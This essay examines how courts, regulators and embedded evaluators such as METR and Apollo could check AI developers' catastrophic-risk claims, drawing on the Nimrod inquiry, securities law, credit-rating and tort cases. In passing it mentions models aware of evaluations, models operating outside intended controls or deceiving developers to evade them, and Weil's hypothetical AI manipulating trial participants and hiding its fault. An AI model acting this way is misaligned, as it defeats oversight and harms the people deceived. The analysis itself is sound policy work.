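Judges may also have to decide about a risk that few people outside a field can assess. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider sued to stop physicists from switching it on. An American judge dismissed their case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on whether the collider was safe. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson asked what a court should do if it had to rule on that question. A judge can't check the physics, and nearly all the people qualified to check it belong to the profession that wants the experiment.

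Johnson proposed that courts examine the quality of the scientific work, the stability of the theory behind it and the incentives of the people vouching for it. A judge can investigate all three without deciding whether a black hole would destroy the Earth.

The collider's safety argument had changed several times. In 1999, physicists assessing an American collider concluded that it could not come close to making black holes. Two years later, theorists predicted that the Large Hadron Collider might make one every second if space had extra dimensions. In 2003, a safety group at CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider, relied on the theory that such black holes would evaporate almost at once, though nobody had observed a black hole evaporating. CERN's 2008 safety report added an argument that did not depend on evaporation. If black holes of this kind were dangerous, those created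 by cosmic rays in dense stars would have destroyed the stars long ago, but the stars still exist.

A court applying Johnson's test would want to know why physicists kept changing the argument. Some revision is a good sign, since scientists should revise an argument when critics find a gap in it, and the 2008 version was stronger than the earlier ones. But a judge would have been wrong to accept the 1999 reasoning as final, even if the conclusion was right. As for incentives, four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 report worked at CERN. That does not make their physics wrong, but it is a reason for people with less at stake to check it. CERN asked a panel of outside scientists to review the report, and they endorsed it. They were physicists too, so Johnson's concern about the profession as a whole remained.

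Anthropic's rating for automated research would have done badly on these tests. Its main evidence was the flawed survey, which had only recently replaced the saturated tests. Everyone who answered the survey worked for Anthropic. A non-specialist could have learned all this by asking how the company reached the rating.

### A safety case written to confirm safety

The worst outcome of a review is an endorsement from someone who has not checked the argument. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, exploded over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct, a danger that had been part of the design for decades.

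BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the government's inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE handed over its part with about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. The analysts had rated a fire as improbable in the part of the aircraft where this one probably began.

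The project team had hired the defence company QinetiQ as an independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ approved BAE's work without having read the reports. An onlooker who saw a large document, a respected manufacturer and an independent reviewer would have concluded that the aircraft was safer than it was.

Nancy Leveson, an expert on system safety at MIT, thinks the problem is more basic than carelessness. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that analysts should instead try to show that it is unsafe. Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was just a bad one. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method, though he proposed calling it a "risk case" to discourage people from assuming the system was safe. A written argument also makes mistakes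 easier to trace. Haddon-Cave could trace this one to particular people and pages because they had written down why they thought the aircraft was safe, and a checklist of rules would not have recorded their reasons.

The defenders are right that the Nimrod does not discredit every safety case, but Leveson's objection still holds, because careful people also look for what they expect to find. A practical answer is to give someone the job of attacking the argument and enough time to do it. Anthropic has an internal "stress-testing" team that reviewed the 2025 report alongside METR. Bowman and colleagues also chose the title "risk report" to emphasise that they were describing a level of risk, not trying to prove that it was below a fixed limit. But a change of name achieves little on its own. A few months later, Anthropic asked its staff about abilities it did not expect to see, and rechecked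 only the answers it had not hoped for.

### What evaluators inside the companies can see and publish

QinetiQ had access to the reports but did not read them. Reviewers of AI more often want to read more than the developer will show them, or cannot publish what they have read.

For the May 2026 review, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an internal review and other unpublished material. Anthropic could veto publication. It did not do so and redacted nothing, but such a power makes a favourable review less informative. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of sound safety arguments and 30% of unsound ones. A published approval is then three times as likely for a sound argument as for an unsound one. If the developer instead commissions three such reviews in private, the reviewers make their mistakes independently, and the developer publishes only an approval, it will have one to publish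 for nearly every sound argument and 66% of unsound ones. A published approval is then only about 1.5 times as likely for a sound argument as for an unsound one. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR announce that a review was under way, because readers would have noticed if no review appeared.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise that month. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic named METR as its first embedded evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic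 can no longer veto METR's reports.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes terms that let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for delays before publication. The details differ between evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of the agreements, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms of others.

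| Evaluator | Team or period | What it can see | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Internal tools, with access like an employee's | Some redactions, but no veto |
| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one large training run | Versions of the model, test results and records from that run | The choice of run, redactions and requests for delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and approved staff | Redactions, and whether to confirm what employees said |
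| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents | Which staff Transluce sends, extra access, redactions, and a ban on results about internal-only models |

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked more like contract work than independent assessment.

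In every case, the developer chose its own assessor. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to its employees. Such conversations matter because employees know about problems that an outsider wouldn't think to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* had reported that the limits on its access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

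Reviewers need the right to describe the limits of a review so that readers can distinguish a reviewer who looked and found nothing from one who could not look. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

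Even generous access can produce a report that outsiders cannot check. METR spent August to October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study involved two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at around twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

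The work still revealed how close Anthropic's estimate was to the limit it had stated publicly, which no outsider could have known. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic's public risk report in August had said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how narrow the margin was.

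Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. That concern is serious when the danger being assessed is that AI research will speed up too much. A regulator could keep the evidence secret and still have it checked by giving the same file to a second reviewer, who would write a report before seeing the first reviewer's.

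Reviews also take time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that those models had posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A warning almost four months late is of limited use if models are improving twice as fast as before.

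### Reviewers who depend on the developer

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its assessments, although developers have given it free access to their models. METR therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic for income, but it needs Anthropic's permission to do this kind of work. A reviewer in that position may soften a criticism to avoid losing access, perhaps without noticing.

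In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those people. Gyges argues that professional rules would bar an accountant with such ties from auditing a client, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank has no power to remove its supervisors.

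METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic to criticise the company. It published the May review while Anthropic held a veto, and in November it told readers that Anthropic had withheld most of the best evidence. The charge that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because it could find an argument inadequate but could not make Anthropic produce a better one or stop using the model in the meantime.

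Paying reviewers creates a more familiar conflict of interest. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI.

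Florida uses pooled funding. The state's hurricane catastrophe fund, which collects premiums from home insurers, pays the commission's expenses, so no modelling company can reward or punish its reviewers. The members include the state's insurance consumer advocate, university experts and an actuary from the industry. An AI developer today can turn a reviewer away and still release its model. In Florida, if a company will not show the reviewers how its model works, the commission does not accept the model, and insurers cannot use it to justify their rates.

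## Liability for making a safety claim without a reasonable basis

Courts and regulators can penalise a developer for an unsupported safety claim without first establishing whether the claim was true. They consider whether the developer had a reasonable basis for the claim, judged by what it knew and had checked when it made the claim. They can examine that evidence as soon as the claim is published, without waiting for a catastrophe. US and Australian law have applied this test to advertisements, share offerings and credit ratings, and some US states now apply a version of it to claims about catastrophic AI risk.

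### Evidence before the advertisement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it, so an advertiser who guesses breaks the rule even if the guess is right. The amount of evidence required depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of better evidence and what experts in the field would accept. An advertiser who mentions a particular level of support, such as two clinical trials, must have at least that much.

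The FTC has sometimes considered evidence that a firm gathered after making its claim, but only at the agency's discretion. If firms could always supply the evidence later, they would have little reason to check their claims before making them.

The FTC applied the rule to an AI product in 2025. Workado had claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was over 98% accurate on all types of text. The complaint alleged that this claim was false or misleading, or that Workado could not substantiate it when it was made (Federal Register, 2025). The model behind the tool had been trained to classify only academic writing. The National Law Review reports that independent testing on general-purpose content found an accuracy of 53%, about the same as chance. Under the FTC's final order, Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for any such claim when it makes the claim, and must keep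 that evidence.

Workado's figure was easy to test. A detector that is right 98% of the time would make five or more mistakes on 20 texts in only about one in 26,000 trials, while one that is right 53% of the time would do so in almost 99% of them. A claim about catastrophe cannot be tested this way, but the substantiation rule does not depend on such a test. The FTC would need to show that competent people in the field would not rely on the kind of evidence the developer had. It could use material such as METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey, in which the most reassuring answer covered every probability below 50%.

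The rule applies less clearly to a risk report. A company that tells customers its filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests is making an objective claim about a product, but a risk rating of "low" in a report addressed to the public may be neither objective enough nor close enough to a sale for the rule to apply.

### Opinions that mislead investors

A developer might also defend a rating as only its opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court examined that defence in detail under US securities law in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, sold shares using a registration statement, the document a company must file before offering shares to the public. In it, Omnicare said it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later sued Omnicare for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers,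 and pension funds that had bought the shares sued too.

The trial court dismissed the funds' case because they had not alleged that Omnicare's officers knew they were breaking the law. The appeal court held that it was enough for the opinion to be wrong. The Supreme Court rejected both positions, holding that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be mistaken, but that it can still break the law in other ways.

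A statement of opinion is false if the speaker does not hold the opinion. It can also contain a false statement of fact. In the Court's example, a chief executive says she believes that her company's televisions have the sharpest picture "because we use a patented technology", but the company has none. An opinion can also mislead by leaving out facts about how the speaker formed it. An investor who reads "We believe our conduct is lawful" will assume that the company made some meaningful legal inquiry. If the company consulted no lawyer, or its lawyers advised the opposite, the sentence is misleading even if every executive believed it.

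A company does not have to disclose every doubt. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer did not, leaving out the junior lawyer's view would not make the opinion misleading, even if that lawyer was right. Investors who sue must also identify particular facts that the company omitted, which the Court called "no small task". The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply this test.

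The test would apply to several of Anthropic's claims if they had appeared in a registration statement. Its February statement that its filters worked the same way everywhere was a false claim of fact. Whether it left out too much about the survey behind its automated research rating depends on how much it told readers about the survey's design. Senior people disagreed over the August misalignment rating, so the company would have had more reason to disclose the dispute than a firm with one junior dissenter, and it did disclose it.

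The Court also reasoned that investors read precision as a sign of investigation. An executive who says she believes there are 1.3 million televisions in the warehouse seems to have checked more carefully than one who says she believes there are enough to meet demand. A developer that publishes "1 in 10,000" therefore implies that it did more work than one that publishes "very low", and it faces more legal risk if it did not do that work.

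Investors are also expected to allow for the customs of an industry. If every AI developer based its ratings on weak evidence, a company could argue that investors should have expected no better. The main counterargument is that an opinion implies more when it comes from a speaker with special knowledge than from an ordinary person, and an AI developer knows far more about its models than its investors do.

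### Protection for forecasts

Congress worried in 1995 that lawsuits would stop companies from publishing forecasts, so it created a safe harbour. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* protects a company from private lawsuits over a forecast in either of two main situations. The first is when the company labels the forecast as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could change the result. The second is when the investor cannot prove that an executive who made or approved the forecast actually knew it was false or misleading. A company with good warnings may therefore escape liability without a court deciding what its executives knew.

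The safe harbour covers revenue forecasts, product plans and the assumptions behind them. A bare probability of catastrophe is not obviously covered, although a company could argue that it is an assumption behind its business plan. A statement that a filter is running today is not protected, because it describes the present. The safe harbour also does not require a company to update a forecast when its evidence changes, which matters for an estimate that a new model can make obsolete within weeks.

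Congress excluded initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public, from the legal protection for forecasts. Amanda Rose, a law professor, told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that this exclusion has in practice stopped nearly all public projections by management in such offerings. If Rose is right, companies without this protection mostly respond by publishing no forecasts.

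### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also warned that misaligned models might undermine its own safety research, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. The risk section was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to a chart published with *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

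Readers disagreed about how candid Anthropic's S-1 filing was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. The length of the section does not show how candid it is, because a statement that something "could" happen is equally true whether the chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion.

No court has ruled on these warnings, so how *Omnicare* applies to them is unsettled, but they appear to mostly protect the company. Under *Omnicare*, a company can avoid liability by disclosing the basis for an opinion or making clear how tentative it is. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that models' awareness of evaluations creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". An investor who had read that would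 struggle to claim later that the company had presented its safety tests as conclusive.

A warning can still mislead if it describes as a possibility something that has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook over its warning that outsiders could misuse its data. The investors alleged that Facebook already knew the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Anthropic warned that its models might operate outside its intended controls, and some already had. But it had made those incidents public in the summer, so investors would need to find an important incident it had kept private.

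They might also point to the beliefs of Anthropic's staff. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The company's risk reports rate its risks as "low". These statements do not necessarily conflict, because Amodei's figure covers all AI over an open-ended period, while the reports cover Anthropic's models over a much shorter one. But if he had privately put the risk described in a report at 10%, and the company had repeated the "low" rating to investors, that rating could have been an insincere opinion or one that omitted an important fact.

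Even a strong claim under the law on registration statements would compensate only investors, because people who never bought shares cannot sue under it. The law measures damages from the offer price, so buyers generally have nothing to recover while the shares are worth more than that. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and that the price closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading, 19 November. The law also bars claims made more than three years after the offering, so investors would be too late to sue under it if an omission from the prospectus came to light only after a catastrophe in 2031.

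### The credit rating that no competent agency would have given

The closest precedent for holding an expert to a claim about a small probability comes from Australia. In 2006 the bank ABN AMRO designed the Rembrandt notes, a complicated investment called a constant proportion debt obligation. The credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's gave them its highest rating, AAA, which meant that their capacity to pay was "extremely strong" and corresponded to a chance of default below 1% over ten years. Local Government Financial Services, which invested on behalf of councils in New South Wales, bought the notes and sold many of them to councils, including Bathurst's.

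The notes were a bet that about 250 large companies in North America and Europe would keep paying their debts. The bet lost money when investors became more worried about those companies. After a loss, the fund raised its stake, up to a limit of 15 times the sum invested, to win the money back. The fund would close if it fell to about a tenth of its starting value. This happened in October 2008, during the financial crisis, and the councils lost about 90% of their money.

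In 2012 Justice Jayne Jagot of the Federal Court of Australia held Standard & Poor's liable for its rating of the notes. She reconstructed what the agency had known and done in 2006 and examined each input to the model behind the rating, rather than inferring from the notes' failure that the rating must have been wrong.

The most important input was volatility, a measure of how sharply the price of insuring the companies' debts moved. The scheme could survive small swings, but large ones would make it raise its stake and then lose again. Standard & Poor's assumed a volatility of 15%, a figure it took without checking from ABN AMRO, the bank that wanted the rating. The price history available at the time showed much larger swings.

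A simplified example shows why the volatility figure mattered so much. Suppose the notes fail if prices move more than 2.5 standard deviations in the wrong direction, where a standard deviation is the typical size of a move. If prices follow a bell curve, the chance of failure is about 0.6%. If the true volatility is twice the assumed figure, the same move is only 1.25 standard deviations, and the chance is about 10.6%. That is about 17 times the claimed chance, even if the rest of the model is correct.

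Jagot concluded that no reasonably competent agency could have given the notes a AAA rating. The rating was misleading because it implied that the agency had reasonable grounds for it and had taken reasonable care, and neither was true. Standard & Poor's argued that a rating was only an opinion, that it had published disclaimers, and that it had no contract with the councils. Jagot rejected this defence because the agency knew that investors would rely on the rating and the councils could not check it themselves. She divided responsibility equally between the agency, the bank and the company that had sold the notes. In 2014 three appeal judges upheld the finding against Standard & Poor's.

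A court could examine an AI developer's rating in much the same way, asking who supplied each input, whether anyone had checked it, and how much the conclusion would change if the input were wrong. Anthropic's assumption that its filters ran everywhere resembles the volatility figure because it was a false input that affected the whole rating and that better checking could have caught. But Anthropic had run some checks and found the error itself, so a judge might well decide that the company had taken reasonable care.

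Other AI inputs would be much harder to judge. The court could compare Standard & Poor's figure with market data and hear from experts who rated similar products professionally. Nobody has comparable data on how often a misaligned model would evade monitoring, and assessors do not agree on what a competent estimate looks like. A judge could more easily find that a developer had ignored an obvious check than that no competent assessor could have reached its final figure.

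The case also began only after the councils lost their money, and the appeal ended eight years after they bought the notes. The legal standard did not depend on the outcome, but without a loss the councils would have had no reason to sue.

### State laws on claims about catastrophic AI risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the state act before any loss occurs. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), its central rule bars developers of the most powerful models from making "materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk" or about how they manage that risk. The law also bars large developers, those with at least $500 million in annual revenue, from misleading people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

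The law exempts a statement that the developer made "in good faith" and that was "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that sincerely believes its models are safe, but has no adequate grounds for the belief, does not qualify because its statement was not reasonable. This is close to a reasonable-basis rule, although California, unlike the FTC, does not expressly require developers to have evidence before they make a claim.

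The definition of catastrophic risk limits what the ban covers. Under ETO AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025), harm from a single incident counts only if the model helps create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. An analysis for the California Assembly lists exclusions, including lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could easily find elsewhere. A developer could therefore mislead the public about a slow shift in power caused by AI research without clearly breaking the ban.

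Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* gives the maximum fine for a large developer as $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A finding that it had misled the public would probably harm it more through lost trust than through the fine.

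The state gets some of the evidence it would need. Large developers must send it their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. An official could compare these private filings with the company's public statements.

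An early accusation under the law shows how hard it can be to establish a violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI had not applied. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. A clearer framework would have left less room for this dispute over what OpenAI had promised.

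New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois statute, SB 315, as closely following California's and New York's.

| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Annual outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | No |
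| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Yes |

New York's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators originally included an audit requirement but removed it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

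The Illinois audit will test whether a company complies with its own framework. It could have caught a filter that was off if the framework promised the filter would be on, but it would not catch a careless estimate made under a framework with low standards. Akerman, another law firm, compares the Illinois law to securities regulation because the state requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge whether a model is acceptable. However, the public cannot opt out of a catastrophe the way investors can decline to buy shares when they dislike a disclosure.

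### Criminal penalties for hiding safety information

Britain has gone further with self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company responsible for an authorised vehicle commits an offence if it gives the authorities false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds information they require. The company has a defence if it shows that it took all reasonable precautions. An individual can face up to two years in prison, or up to 14 for the aggravated offence, which applies when someone has died or been seriously injured.

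The Act covers withheld information as well as false statements, so a car company cannot avoid liability by leaving a bad test result out of its application if the authorities have asked for such results. The basic offence does not require an accident. But the Act works only where officials know what to ask for, and they know much more about how cars fail than about how an advanced AI model might fail. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience of how it works.

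### Silence, vagueness and hindsight

A developer can avoid making a false claim about catastrophe by making no claim at all. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban on false claims gives AI companies a reason to avoid the subject altogether, in interviews as well as in formal reports. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith should reassure a careful company, but its lawyers may still advise silence because defending even a reasonable statement costs money.

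Omnicare made the same objection about investors, but the Supreme Court was unconvinced. It reasoned that sellers will keep making claims about their products because they want to sell them, and it knew of no sign that earlier liability for misleading opinions had silenced them. That reasoning is weaker for catastrophic risk. A company gains customers by calling its product safe, but few by publishing a 1 in 10,000 chance of mass death. It can get most of the commercial benefit from a phrase like "we take safety seriously", which is too vague to prove false. Rose's account of share offerings also suggests that companies often stay silent when forecasts carry legal risk.

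Hindsight creates the opposite danger, that courts will punish careful people. In an experiment published in 1995, Kamin and Rachlinski asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% thought it should. They told others that the city had not paid and a flood had followed, and 57% of them judged the city negligent. Both groups had the same evidence about how likely a flood was.

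After a disaster, a court may have to judge reassurances given beforehand, as happened in Italy. By March 2009, small tremors had been shaking the city of L'Aquila for months. On 31 March, a group of scientists and officials met there to assess the risk. Bernardo De Bernardinis, then deputy head of the national civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. On 6 April, an earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors argued that some victims would have gone outside after a tremor if they had not been reassured.

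In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many scientists protested that the court was punishing the defendants for failing to predict an earthquake. The trial judge maintained that they were at fault for assessing the risk superficially and for what the public heard about it. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years.

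A reasonable-basis test can distinguish between the statements in that case without considering whether the earthquake happened. De Bernardinis's televised reassurance lacked a sound basis when he gave it, because the energy released by small tremors does not make a large earthquake impossible. A statement that a large earthquake was unlikely but could not be ruled out would have had a sound basis both before and after the earthquake.

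The trial also shows that when enforcement starts with a disaster, it is arbitrary, because punishment depends mainly on luck. Suppose 1 in 100 such series of tremors ends in a large earthquake. If 100 officials declare that there is no danger, all of them are equally careless, but only about one will face a prosecutor. A careful official who announces a 1% risk has the same 1 in 100 chance of having to defend that figure after a large earthquake. The FTC and California's attorney general can avoid this problem by examining claims before anything goes wrong.

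### Making silence cost more than a careful estimate

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) calls for AI companies to publish a second prospectus about the risks to non-investors, whom securities law leaves out. It would have to include probabilities to be more useful than another long list of things that could happen.

A duty to state an estimate would change a developer's incentives. Without that duty, a company that sees a 5% chance of a $1 million fine for publishing an estimate faces an expected cost of $50,000 if it publishes and nothing if it stays silent. If giving no estimate meant a certain fine of $1 million, publishing would be much cheaper. The law would have to require a checkable figure, because otherwise developers would comply with a phrase such as "very low", as the European Union's code allows.

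Legislators could combine the duty to have a reasonable basis for safety claims with a narrower version of the safe harbour. A developer whose estimate later proved wrong would be protected if it had disclosed its main evidence and any serious internal disagreement. It would lose the protection if it had skipped an obvious check or hidden a contrary result. Companies get protection for forecasts about share offerings by issuing warnings, which are easy to produce in large numbers. An AI developer would instead have to give a figure and reasons that others could examine.

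The developer could limit hindsight bias by depositing its evidence with the regulator on the day it published the estimate, which would extend Workado's duty to keep records. If a dispute arose later, assessors who did not know what had happened since could read the file and decide whether the evidence supported the estimate. After a famous disaster, every assessor would know the outcome, which is a reason to have someone judge a sample of files every year.

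In the United States, a duty to state an estimate could be challenged under the First Amendment. Courts allow the government to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures from businesses, but are more suspicious when it requires opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that the probability of an AI catastrophe is at least as controversial. The state would have a stronger case for requiring facts, such as test results and the hours each safeguard was off, and letting outsiders calculate the probability.

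## Damages for near misses and strict liability for catastrophe

A developer that does not disclose its model's risks can still face a lawsuit if the model injures someone. Tort law, the branch of civil law that covers injuries outside contracts, makes people and companies pay for certain harms they cause. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them without a regulator having to specify how.

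Catastrophes weaken that incentive, because a court can act only after the harm, when the developer may be unable to pay or the court may no longer exist.

### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. It then takes too little care, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. The last three columns of the table follow from his figures, assuming the developer must pay for any harm up to the limit of its assets.

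| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected loss | Developer's cost plus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

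Moving from the basic programme to the comprehensive one would cost $190 million and prevent $1.8 billion in expected harm. The developer will still choose the basic one, because it can never lose more than $5 billion. It also gains nothing by making a disaster smaller unless the damage falls below $5 billion.

Other companies could cover part of the shortfall. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make rival developers share financial responsibility for each other's catastrophic failures, which would give each a reason to share safety tools. But ten companies of this size would have only $50 billion between them, a quarter of the damage in the example.

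### Charging for the catastrophe when a smaller harm occurs

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to make developers pay for catastrophic risk before any catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes using punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's loss. If a model causes a small harm that could easily have been much worse, the developer would also pay for the larger harm it risked.

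Weil's example in *Your AI Breaks It?* is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. Its behavior shows that it will deceive people to reach a goal. A more capable system with the same fault might have hidden it until it could do far more damage.

Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, but no court could collect $10 trillion. Suppose also that the same fault has a 10% chance of causing a smaller harm that a court can deal with. If the developer pays $100 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller harm occurs, its expected payment is also $10 billion, which gives it the right incentive even though nobody will ever sue over the catastrophe.

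Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing the award between plaintiffs:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

S is one plaintiff's punitive damages, and N is the expected loss from catastrophes too large to compensate, here $10 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total expected compensable harm from the developer's conduct. If the smaller harm has a 10% chance of happening and would cost 1,000 patients $1 million each, CT is $100 million. Leaving aside the last fraction, each patient would receive $100 million, or $100 billion in total.

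CT must be the harm expected in advance. Weil suggests that courts could estimate it by adding up the harm the system has actually done, but in this example that estimate would be $1 billion. The awards would then total only $10 billion, and the developer's expected payment would be $1 billion, a tenth of what it should be.

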